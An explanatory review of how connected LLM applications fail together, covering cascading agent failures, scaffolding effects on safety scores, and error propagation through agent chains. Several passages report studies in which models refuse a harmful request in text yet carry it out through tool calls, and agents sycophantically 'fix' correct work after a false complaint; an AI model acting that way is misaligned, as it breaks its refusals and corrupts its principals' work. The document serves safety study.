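# Situational and Systemic Risks from Interacting LLM Applications

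## Why connected LLM applications are a different safety problem

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. On its own, a model only turns one text into another. To make it useful, a company builds an LLM application, which is a product or service that connects the model to standing instructions, data sources, software tools, filters and a group of users. One model can be used in thousands of applications, from a tutoring service to a tool that sorts insurance claims.

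An agent is an LLM application that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the boundary between agents and other applications is blurry. It reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and uses "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Two firms can therefore create one without intending to, if each installs an agent and they then do business through those agents.

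Safety testing mostly doesn't cover connected applications. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Even if a model passes all its developer's tests and an application built around it passes all its owner's tests, harm can still come from where the application runs or what it connects to.

### An order that goes wrong

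In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small chain of household shops uses a purchasing agent to keep its shelves stocked. The agent buys from a supplier, whose sales agent quotes prices and reserves stock. The chain's bank uses a third application to check each payment request for fraud. This fraud checker either passes the request, holds it for a human reviewer or freezes the account. Each of the three organisations has tested its own application.

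The rules are sensible. If a payment stalls, the purchasing agent waits for the bank, but looks for another way to pay if waiting would lose the goods. The sales agent reserves goods for thirty minutes and then releases them to other buyers. The fraud checker holds any payment much larger than the customer's usual payments. It also freezes an account that sends a burst of similar payments to one recipient, a common sign that a thief is emptying it.

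Then a heatwave arrives. The purchasing agent, which normally orders forty fans, orders four hundred, and the sales agent reserves them. The payment is ten times the usual size, so the fraud checker holds it for a reviewer, who will need about two hours. The reservation will expire long before then, so the purchasing agent splits the bill into ten payments of ordinary size, which its rules allow. Ten equal payments to one recipient within a minute match the fraud checker's pattern for theft, and it freezes the account. As a result, the shops have no fans in the hottest week of the year, the supplier loses the sale, and the chain cannot pay its staff on Friday.

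It is hard to identify the faulty part. The rule about finding another way to pay is useful when a payment stalls for a trivial technical reason, though it looks careless in hindsight. It causes harm only when combined with a thirty-minute deadline and a checker that counts payments.

This story involves two kinds of risk. One is situational risk, which depends on where and how people use a model. This is a working definition, since the literature has no standard one. The bank tuned its fraud checker on human customers, who almost never send ten payments in a minute, so the burst rule works well for them. Software customers send bursts for innocent reasons, so the rule works less well for them, even though the checker's model and instructions haven't changed.

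Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails or does harm because its parts are connected or similar, though published classifications word the definition differently. In this example, the connections caused the harm, because a deadline and a retry turned one cautious hold at the bank into a frozen payroll. Similarity between applications could have made it worse. If a thousand shops had used the same purchasing agent, the same heatwave might have frozen a thousand accounts in an afternoon. Situational and systemic risks overlap because other applications are part of any application's surroundings.

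Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this sort in a small simulation. They fine-tuned (gave extra training to) two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on driving conventions. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described pictures of road scenes, and the two drivers chose their actions based on the descriptions. Pairs of drivers failed in 2 of 40 runs without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it, typically by leaving the emergency vehicle no clear path. The researchers created the conflict deliberately and used models that are now very dated, so the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate for real roads. But either convention is safe among drivers who share it, and a driving test conducted in one country could not have exposed the problem.

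*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), an essay written with Harry Law, argues more generally that agents can each be aligned, meaning that they behave in accordance with human values, without being aligned as a collective. It gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that set out from a harbour. When a radio warning reports whales, ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a full catch, which raises the question of how many will turn back next time. This is a parable, not supported by data, and the harm arises differently than in the shop example. Crews that turn back lose money and less scrupulous crews profit, whereas the account in the shop example was frozen without anyone acting unscrupulously.

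### Why testing pairs falls behind

Testing applications together for problems that arise between them takes much longer as applications are added, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of applications. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n applications, so ten applications have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. A team that tested one pair a day would need about six and a half weeks to test all the pairs among ten applications, and thirteen and a half years for a hundred. Whenever an owner updated one of the hundred applications, 99 of the results would be out of date.

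The variety of connected applications matters as much as their number. A hundred exact copies of one application form only one kind of pair to test, although the copies also share their flaws. With k different kinds of application, there are k(k + 1)/2 kinds of pair to test, counting each kind paired with itself. The number of applications determines how often these pairs interact in real use. A fault that appears once in a million exchanges will turn up about every 27 years at a hundred exchanges a day, and daily at a million exchanges a day.

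Testing every pair of applications would still have missed the frozen account. When the purchasing agent is tested with the sales agent, the payment goes through and the fans arrive. When it is tested with the fraud checker, the payment stalls, the agent waits because it has no deadline, and the reviewer clears the payment two hours later. The supplier's and the bank's applications have only routine dealings with each other. The failure occurs only when all three applications interact, and a hundred applications can form 161,700 different groups of three.

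These are counts of possible links, most of which never become actual ones. A shop's purchasing agent may deal with five suppliers and a bank and never exchange a message with a hospital's appointment system. The number of actual links depends on the topology, the pattern of which applications send information or instructions to which others. If a hundred applications include one coordinator and the rest talk only to it, there are 99 links. So 4,950 is the maximum number of direct pairs, and it makes sense to start testing with the connections that exist. But a map of messages can miss indirect effects. For example, two purchasing agents that have never communicated still affect each other when both try to buy the last four hundred fans.

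The actual number has stayed low partly because connecting applications took a lot of engineering work, but that work is shrinking. Until recently, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), agents built on different software could not hand work to each other unless engineers wrote code for each pairing. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025 and the foundation now hosts, removes that requirement. A company publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handover. A hundred applications then need a hundred connections to the standard instead of up to 4,950 separate pieces of code, but the work of testing them has not fallen comparably.

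### System accidents and systemic risk

People worried about failures between sound parts long before language models existed. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Charles Perrow (2012), a sociologist of organisations, recalls writing a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluding that the plant's structure explained it. He developed the idea in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. It requires both interactive complexity, which lets two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer expected, and tight coupling, which lets the combination spread as a cascade in which each failure makes further ones more likely.

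*Normal Accidents*, a review on the US government patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes a system as complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee the result of an action, and as tightly coupled when a process, once begun, has to finish within a certain time. The review suggests that many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. For example, a surgeon cannot leave an operation half done the way a clinic can postpone an appointment.

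The fan order has both properties. It was complex because nobody at the bank knew about the supplier's thirty-minute rule and nobody at the supplier knew how the bank counted payments. The coupling came from the deadline. If the supplier had reserved goods for two days, the same hold by the same checker would have caused a short delay and no cascade.

Perrow favoured building systems out of modules so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest. Engineers could also test independent modules one at a time, because the design loosened the coupling between them. Separate ownership does not loosen the coupling between LLM applications, even though they look like modules because different firms build, own and test them. If one firm's agent must respond to another's within minutes, the two are tightly coupled.

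He was also strict about what qualified. Fukushima did not, because the plant's operator eventually admitted that it had received warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis and had chosen to ignore them. He judged Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical disaster in the same way: complexity and coupling made them worse, and bad management caused them. This is a useful discipline to carry over to AI. When several applications fail together, the word "systemic" can shelter an owner who knew of the danger and did nothing. (Scholars also dispute whether even the genuine cases are inevitable.)

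The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole financial system or market collapses, rather than one institution whose failure the rest can absorb. A bank that fails cannot repay the banks that lent to it. Depositors elsewhere panic and withdraw their money, other banks sell assets to raise cash, and the sales lower the value of what everyone else holds. Regulators therefore consider how connected a bank is as well as how large. Both parts of the definition used for LLM applications also apply to banks, which are connected by debts and resemble each other because they hold similar assets. Tight coupling let failures cascade in the 2008 crisis, but Perrow did not count the crisis as a pure normal accident, because people inside and outside the banks had given warnings for years and the firms were making too much money to listen.

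Economists who model networks of banks find that links can also stabilize a system, because they spread a loss thinly over many institutions. A shop with accounts at two banks, for example, might well have received its fans. Beyond a certain point, however, the same links spread the failure. The comparison with LLM applications is limited because an analyst can measure a missed debt payment in money and trace it from one balance sheet to the next. LLM applications mostly pass each other text, and the effect of a misleading sentence can't be measured that way. Still, the best-known case of automated systems rapidly triggering one another, the flash crash of 2010, happened in financial markets.

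### How many agents are at work, and how often they meet

Estimates of how much of this is already happening depend on what they count. The broadest measure covers AI of any kind. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, though most of that use may not involve agents.

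Developers are releasing more agents as products. Of the thirty leading agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 24 were released or given major new agent features during 2024 and 2025. Agents for businesses work at level 1 or 2 on the index's autonomy scale while a firm is setting them up, and at levels 3 to 5, with less human involvement, once deployed. Companies are also using more groups of agents together. Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI* reports that multi-agent use grew by 327% over four months of 2025 in usage data from Databricks, a data-software company. Databricks sells tools for building multi-agent systems, and the growth may be from a very low base, since the article gives no starting figure.

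Contact between companies is harder to measure, and shopping gives the best view of it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, put agent-placed orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 at 197 times their 2025 peak-season level. Such a large multiple usually means that last year's number was tiny. In June, an executive at Adyen, a payments company, described the industry as "barely off zero" in PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026). An order placed by an agent also isn't necessarily received by another agent. Only 20% of the agent orders Forter recorded in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol, a channel built for software buyers.

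Most agent visits to shops do not appear to be purchases. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports October figures from the security firm HUMAN, in which 85% of agent requests to websites landed on product and search pages. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of all the requests, so the traffic is much less varied than one would expect from the number of agent products.

Support for A2A, a standard for direct dealings between agents, grew from just over 50 organisations to more than 150 in a year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). More than 60 also back a companion standard for payments. However, supporting a standard takes little effort, and the count doesn't measure traffic. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains for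 public agent cards and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains.

That count is low partly because they searched public websites. Agents can also find each other through private registries or addresses that engineers type in, and such a search will not find those links. Some of them are large. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its phones' operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect, so users can ask the phone's assistant to send a WeChat message or start a call. None of these sources gives a daily count of these exchanges.

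## How the setting of an application changes the risk

An LLM application can fail in ways its model never did in testing, even if it never communicates with another application. In an application, other text surrounds the question and software may act on the answer, neither of which happens in a basic test of the model alone.

A model's instructions, the information it receives, the tools it can use and the user's request can each change how often it gives a wrong answer and what that answer leads to. In an application that summarises hospital patients' notes, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every request. A search program adds relevant passages from the patient's record, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The developer also decides which tools the model can use, such as one that sends a prescription to the pharmacy. A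 doctor then types a request.

### One wrong answer in three settings

Suppose a model misreads 2.5 as 25. In a chat window, its answer to a tourist puts the beach 25 kilometres from the hotel. The tourist may check a map and notice the error, or may pay for a taxi instead of walking.

In a medical summary, the same slip turns a daily dose of 2.5 milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, into 25. Over several days, that could cause fatal bleeding. A pharmacist would probably question the dose. But the summary exists so that busy staff don't have to read the original notes, and a correctly formatted entry gives them little reason to check. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) uses a method from accident research to describe how a believable error can get past reviewers and shape a decision even though no single step has malfunctioned.

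Suppose an agent with access to a bank account pays $25,000 on a $2,500 invoice. Nobody checks the amount first, because the agent makes the payment directly instead of giving a person an answer to read.

| Setting | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who might notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | A wasted taxi fare | The fare is gone, but it is small | The tourist, by looking at a map |
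| Medical summary | Serious injury or death | Staff can correct the dose, but cannot always reverse a bleed | A doctor or pharmacist, if they check |
| Agent with a bank account | $22,500 overpaid | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Perhaps nobody until the next statement |

The expected harm per answer is e × (1 − d) × s, where e is the chance of a wrong answer, d is the chance that someone catches it in time, and s is the damage left after any attempt to undo it. As an invented example, suppose e is one in a thousand in every setting. If tourists catch nine errors in ten and each of the others costs a $20 taxi, the expected harm is a fifth of a cent per answer. If the agent's owner catches one error in five and recovers half the overpayment from the rest, the expected harm is $9 per answer, or 4,500 times as much. A test of the model alone could measure only e, because d and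 s depend on the setting.

Real agents have made this sort of mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have made customers responsible for whatever their AI agents do in their accounts, including mistakes. The terms change who bears the loss without changing the agent.

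The best public data on reversibility come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls, the requests a model makes to outside software. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These averages are reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, and the company could not tell whether a trade ordered by an agent went through.

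The chance that someone notices a problem also changes as people get used to a tool. Newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. But an application whose owner assumed that someone would approve every step could become riskier as its users gain experience, even if its model and code stay the same.

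### How the layers change the answer itself

The formula held e constant across settings, but in practice it varies. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares matched versions of harmful requests, some written for plain chat and some for a model with tools that could wire money or change a student's grade. Of the requests a model refused in chat, the share on which it took a forbidden action when it had tools ranged from 10% to 52% across the five models. Qwen3-14B, which had the highest share, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but took a forbidden action on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools.

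In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a request in its text while making a tool call that carried it out.

Gupta and colleagues' tool versions named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the permissions. The models they tested were also open-weight and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, the team found part of the mechanism. Refusal tends to accompany a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

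The system prompt matters too. Safety reminders cut Llama-3.1-70B's share of forbidden actions from 37% to 11%, while a prompt that encouraged tool use raised Mistral-7B's from 25% to 49%. A developer might add that encouragement simply to make a sluggish assistant more useful. (It had the opposite effect on Llama, whose share fell to 25%, so developers can't easily guess the result.)

Harmless documents can also make answers less safe. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when the retrieved documents were labelled safe. Some of those documents may have been harmful, because the filter that labelled them was mainly trained to judge answers. The longer prompt may also have contributed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates the effect of prompt length from that of document content by comparing no documents,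 random documents, documents on the topic and documents containing the exact answer. The random documents lengthen the prompt without adding anything relevant.

The user's apparent identity can also change how a model responds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites the IatroBench benchmark, in which all five models it could test gave less information about a clinical case when the user appeared to be a patient than when the user appeared to be a physician. A developer who tested a medical assistant only with doctors would not learn how it responds to patients.

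### Who controls each layer, and what they can see

Different organisations usually run these layers. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* that evaluators mostly test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. Testing the model alone misses whatever happens later in the supply chain, while testing the application may reveal a failure but often not its cause. They use "cascade" to mean all the accumulated effects of components on one another, which includes one component dampening another's effect as well as failures that spread.

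| Actor | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, built-in refusals, model updates | What the application does with an answer |
| Hosting company | Servers, and sometimes compression that makes the model cheaper to run | What the answers are for |
| Application developer | System prompt, documents, tools, filters | The model's training, and the workings of outside services |
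| Outside service, such as a content filter | Its own classifier and thresholds | What its verdict sets off |
| User | Requests and saved preferences | Nearly everything between the request and the reply |

Anthropic's study confirms the first row. The company cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and it cannot see any human review that happens afterwards.

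Neumann and Singh give the example of an imaginary workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a mental-health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a model, which writes a suitable reply. As a result, a moment of stress is treated as a high-priority case with a formal report.

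Each component did roughly what its owner wanted. If the outside service then lowered its threshold to miss fewer real crises, the change might be sensible and might improve results on the service's own tests. But more employees would be the subject of formal reports, and the service's engineers might not know that such reports exist.

Neumann and Singh don't measure how often this happens. Gringras measured a case in which one layer removed something that another relied on. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, meaning code that organises a model's work into several steps. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the results. It lowered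 the average score from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and scores apparently fell because the splitting step dropped the answer options from nearly all the parts. Some of the fall may therefore come from a damaged test rather than a less safe model. When Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions, most scores differed by 5 to 20 points. Whatever the cause, the bare model's score did not predict the score inside that scaffold.

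The setting can also change over time. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, warns of version drift, where a provider's update to a model changes the format of its answers or the order of its tool calls. This can break a workflow even if its owner hasn't changed the code.

### Faults before, during and after the answer

Vinay sorts fifteen failure modes by where they arise.

| Before the answer | During the answer | After the answer |
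|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incomplete prompts | Hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements | Calls to tools that don't exist, or with invalid inputs |
| Prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions in untrusted text | Self-contradiction | Breakdowns in the outside tools themselves |
| Lost or cut-off context | Plans that stall or loop | Communication breakdowns between agents |
| Inputs from an unfamiliar field | Overconfidence | Answers that break business rules |
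| Conflicting instructions | Failure to follow the task's constraints | Lower accuracy caused by cost-cutting |

The warfarin error could belong in any column. A scanner might lose the decimal point before the model receives the note. The model might receive "2.5" and write "25". Or the model might write "2.5 mg" correctly, and the pharmacy's software might drop the decimal point because it is set up for whole numbers. The patient gets the same wrong dose in each case, but the repair falls to whoever runs the part that failed. Retraining the model would fix only the second case.

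A company that saves money by shortening the context or switching to a weaker model does so before the model answers, but Vinay lists cost-cutting with the faults that come after the answer. Vinay's conclusion that these breakdowns are system failures, not model failures, also goes too far, because the middle column of the taxonomy consists of errors that, by Vinay's own definition, occur inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Vinay doesn't report how often each failure mode occurs, so the taxonomy is more useful for deciding where to look than what to fix first.

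### What the model carries into every setting

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Safety work on the most advanced AI models typically looks beyond any one application, at questions such as whether a model could evade human control.

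*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case that risk depends on context. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. Filters that scan incoming mail and links are a better defence because they have the information the model lacks.

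This argument is strongest when the model has little context. An agent that writes the email and also builds the fake login page has much more context, though a careful criminal could give the two jobs to different agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument mainly concerns misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

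The reply *ai safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. For example, if the model itself misreads decimals, the error will affect the tourist, the patient and the agent's owner, and one fix to the model would help all three. A spending limit would protect only the owner, but it would also guard against errors nobody has discovered yet.

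In Gringras's results, the size of one model's safety lead over another depended on the scaffold. When the models answered directly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% on the combined safety benchmarks and Llama 4 scored 67.0%, a gap of 18 points. Opus kept a lead of 13 or 14 points in the two milder scaffolds, so much of the difference came from the model itself, but under map-reduce the lead shrank to less than two points. On questions that tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't estimate how a model will score in a scaffold by subtracting a standard amount from its published score.

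## How errors pass from one model to the next

An error does more damage once other applications treat it as fact. In the hospital example, a model's summary changed a daily warfarin dose from 2.5 milligrams to 25. Suppose a second application writes the discharge letter from that summary, a third orders tablets from the letter, and a fourth reminds the patient to take them. All three copy "25 mg" correctly. Because all four records give the same wrong dose, a nurse can't find the error by comparing them.

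### The arithmetic of a chain

In the simplest model of a multi-step process, the result is right only if every step is right. If each of n steps is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody catches them, the chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. Fifty steps at 99% each would succeed about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

A chain is much more reliable if its steps catch their own errors. If each step repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that it passes one on falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − c). If c is 80%, one step in 500 passes on an error instead of one in 100, and the fifty-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

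"Independent" means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Real errors tend to cluster, because a smudged scan or an ambiguous request can cause trouble at many steps of the same job. In an extreme case, 1% of jobs go wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly. Each step is still right 99% of the time, but 99% of jobs succeed, compared with 61% if errors were independent. However, clustering makes errors harder to catch. A model that misread a smudged scan will probably misread it again when it checks its own work, so a model that catches 80% of ordinary slips may catch a much smaller share of errors in the hard cases.

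The 80% figure also assumes that every noticed error gets fixed. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured noticing and fixing separately in tests of self-correction and debate between agents, using maths and science questions. After a model had decided not to rely on an earlier answer, it still gave a wrong answer in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the models and questions. If the fifty-step chain detects 80% of its errors but fails to fix the detected ones at those rates, it succeeds only 62% to 73% of the time. Some of the questions came from maths competitions, though, and a miscopied dose is much easier to correct.

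A check can also introduce errors into correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents respond when someone falsely reports a mistake. In about 35% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol confessed to the supposed mistake and damaged correct work. In one task, an employee pastes a line of text with the false claim that an approved dollar-to-euro rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and tells the agent to have a sub-agent edit the file. GPT-5.6-Sol's sub-agent changed the file and then validated the new value. Grok-4.5 also accepted the claim, but the run ended before its sub-agent had edited anything.

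Even rare false alarms add up over a long chain. Suppose each step still repairs 80% of its errors but also turns one correct result in a hundred into an error. The fifty-step chain then succeeds about 55% of the time, which is worse than with no checking.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, provide data to compare with the formula. They gave a model a real document and an editing task, such as splitting a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then told it to reverse the edit. A perfect model would restore the original. They chained ten of these round trips, starting a fresh session for every edit, and repeated the exercise in 52 fields of work. By the end, the three best of the 19 models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. (The three were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, and their developers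 have since released stronger ones.)

Gemini's documents scored 96.8% for similarity to the original after one round trip. If every later trip had done the same proportion of damage, the score after ten would have been 72%. It was 80.9%, possibly because the editing tasks repeated and later edits had less left to damage. This calculation works less well for comparing models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, which implies about 40% for both after ten, but GPT 5 ended at 48% and Kimi at 64%. A company therefore can't predict the result of fifty handovers by testing one.

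### What gets lost when models retell a text

In the children's game of telephone, a message changes as players whisper it along a line. Hammond and colleagues tested for a similar effect using 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each original article, and GPT-3.5 tried to answer them from each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

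That result is dated, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The model also both wrote the texts and answered the questions about them, so some wrong answers may come from misreading a fact that was still there. It is also reasonable for a comic version of a news story to leave out a date.

Stronger models do much better when they only have to pass facts on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due, and sent them through six handovers in which each model received only the previous message. A strong commercial model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in all five message formats tested, and telling it to analyse the brief before passing it on made no measurable difference. The best results came from ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers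 exactly, which preserved all the facts.

A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), kept only 61% to 82% of the facts. This matters because, as Zeng notes, companies are moving small models into these handover roles to save money. When the small model converted the brief into JSON, a rigid format, it lost 20% of the facts at the first handover but fewer than 5 percentage points more over the next five handovers, compared with about 22 points in free prose. A developer who tested only one handover would have rejected JSON, even though it finished second of the five formats.

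Zeng also planted an error by having a program replace one person's name with a plausible wrong one after the third handover. The wrong name survived to the sixth handover in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, with no detectable damage to the other facts in the brief. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so later models could not have detected the error. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, but a stronger one would presumably copy the wrong name even more reliably. Accurate copying preserves false statements as well as true ones, which is also why the discharge letter and the tablet order went wrong.

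Chains do far worse when each step has to rework the text than when it does not. Zeng cites an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and attributes the difference to what each stage had to do. Instructions also matter: when *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an earlier telephone game, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster if the models were not told to be accurate.

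Summarising is the most common kind of reworking, and it removes some kinds of detail before others. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent an invented news story about a city's library renovations through a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each to share "the important parts" with the next. On average, 34% of the story's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first twenty steps. The instruction itself called for some of this loss, but names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Human readers rated the retold stories as more credible and polished than the originals, and remembered fewer of the facts.

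Losing an expression of doubt can create an error. If a doctor writes that a patient "may be allergic to penicillin" and a summary changes this to "is allergic", the patient could miss out on the best drug. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines this kind of shift in repeated rewriting. In some chains of rewrites the shift levelled off, and in others it kept growing in the same direction. Making the models' word choices less random, which reduces other kinds of distortion, didn't fix it.

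*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulates communities in which models write new articles using published ones as sources. In these simulations, errors could stay in circulation without anyone endorsing them, because an article that only mentioned a false detail still passed it to the next writer.

### When agents read each other's messages

In a chain, an error has one chance to pass at each step. In a team whose agents keep reading each other's messages, it has a new chance every round, and an agent that has dropped the error can pick it up again. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this much as epidemiologists model an infection. The paper follows one false claim and uses sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted it at round t. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it.

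The spread rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it on, within one round, to an agent that reads its message. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. A matrix A, which is a square table of numbers, records the links: the entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The probability then changes from one round to the next like this:

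sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − Π (1 − β × aᵢⱼ × sⱼ(t))

Π means "multiply together the brackets for every agent j". The first half of the top line covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The second half covers an agent that newly adopts the claim, and fᵢ is the chance that at least one incoming message succeeds. With β at 0.1, an agent that reads a message from one believer has a 10% chance of adopting the claim that round, and an agent that reads messages from four has a 34% chance.

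While the claim is still rare, each round multiplies its overall level by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value. The level grows if this factor exceeds 1, which happens when βρ(A) > δ. The eigenvalue measures how strongly the links reinforce a claim once its relative levels across the models stay the same from round to round.

For example, suppose five agents all have two-way links to one another, the spread rate is 0.1, the recovery rate is 0.3, and each agent has a 1% chance of holding the claim. Each agent keeps 0.7 percentage points of that chance after recovery and gains 0.1 points from each of the other four, so its chance rises to 1.1%. Here ρ is 4 because each agent has four incoming links.

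If the same agents are arranged in a star, four workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, which is more exposed to the claim because it reads more messages. If the coordinator starts with a 2% chance of holding the claim and each worker starts with 1%, the coordinator keeps 1.4 percentage points and gains 0.4, ending at 1.8%. Each worker keeps 0.7 points and gains 0.2, ending at 0.9%, so both probabilities fall by a tenth.

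| Links among the five agents | ρ(A) | β × ρ(A) | Change per round | Outcome at δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All linked to one another | 4 | 0.40 | × 1.10 | The error grows |
| Star around a coordinator | 2 | 0.20 | × 0.90 | The error dies out |
| Line | about 1.73 | about 0.17 | × 0.87 | The error dies out |

Adding agents can push a network over the threshold even if the new agents are as reliable as the old ones. For n agents, ρ is n − 1 when all of them are linked to each other and the square root of n − 1 in a star. At the rates above, errors begin to grow when a fully linked team gains its fifth agent or a star gains its eleventh. In a line, ρ never reaches 2, so errors die out no matter how long the line gets.

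When messages travel along a line of agents in one direction only, a single error can pass from one end to the other, as the warfarin dose did. Yet ρ is zero for such a line, because nothing comes back to an agent that has already spoken, so the threshold predicts that every error will eventually die out. The model also treats each message as a separate attempt at persuasion, which leaves out herding, where agents follow the majority because it is the majority.

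### Recovery rates and planted errors

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword, had the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and counted how many repeated it. They ran this twenty times for each topology. The fitted spread rates ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and the recovery rates from 0 to 0.025. In the fully linked team, βρ(A) was 1.48 and δ was 0.025, which put the team at about sixty times the threshold. The worked example's recovery rate of 0.3, twelve times the highest fitted rate, looks very optimistic.

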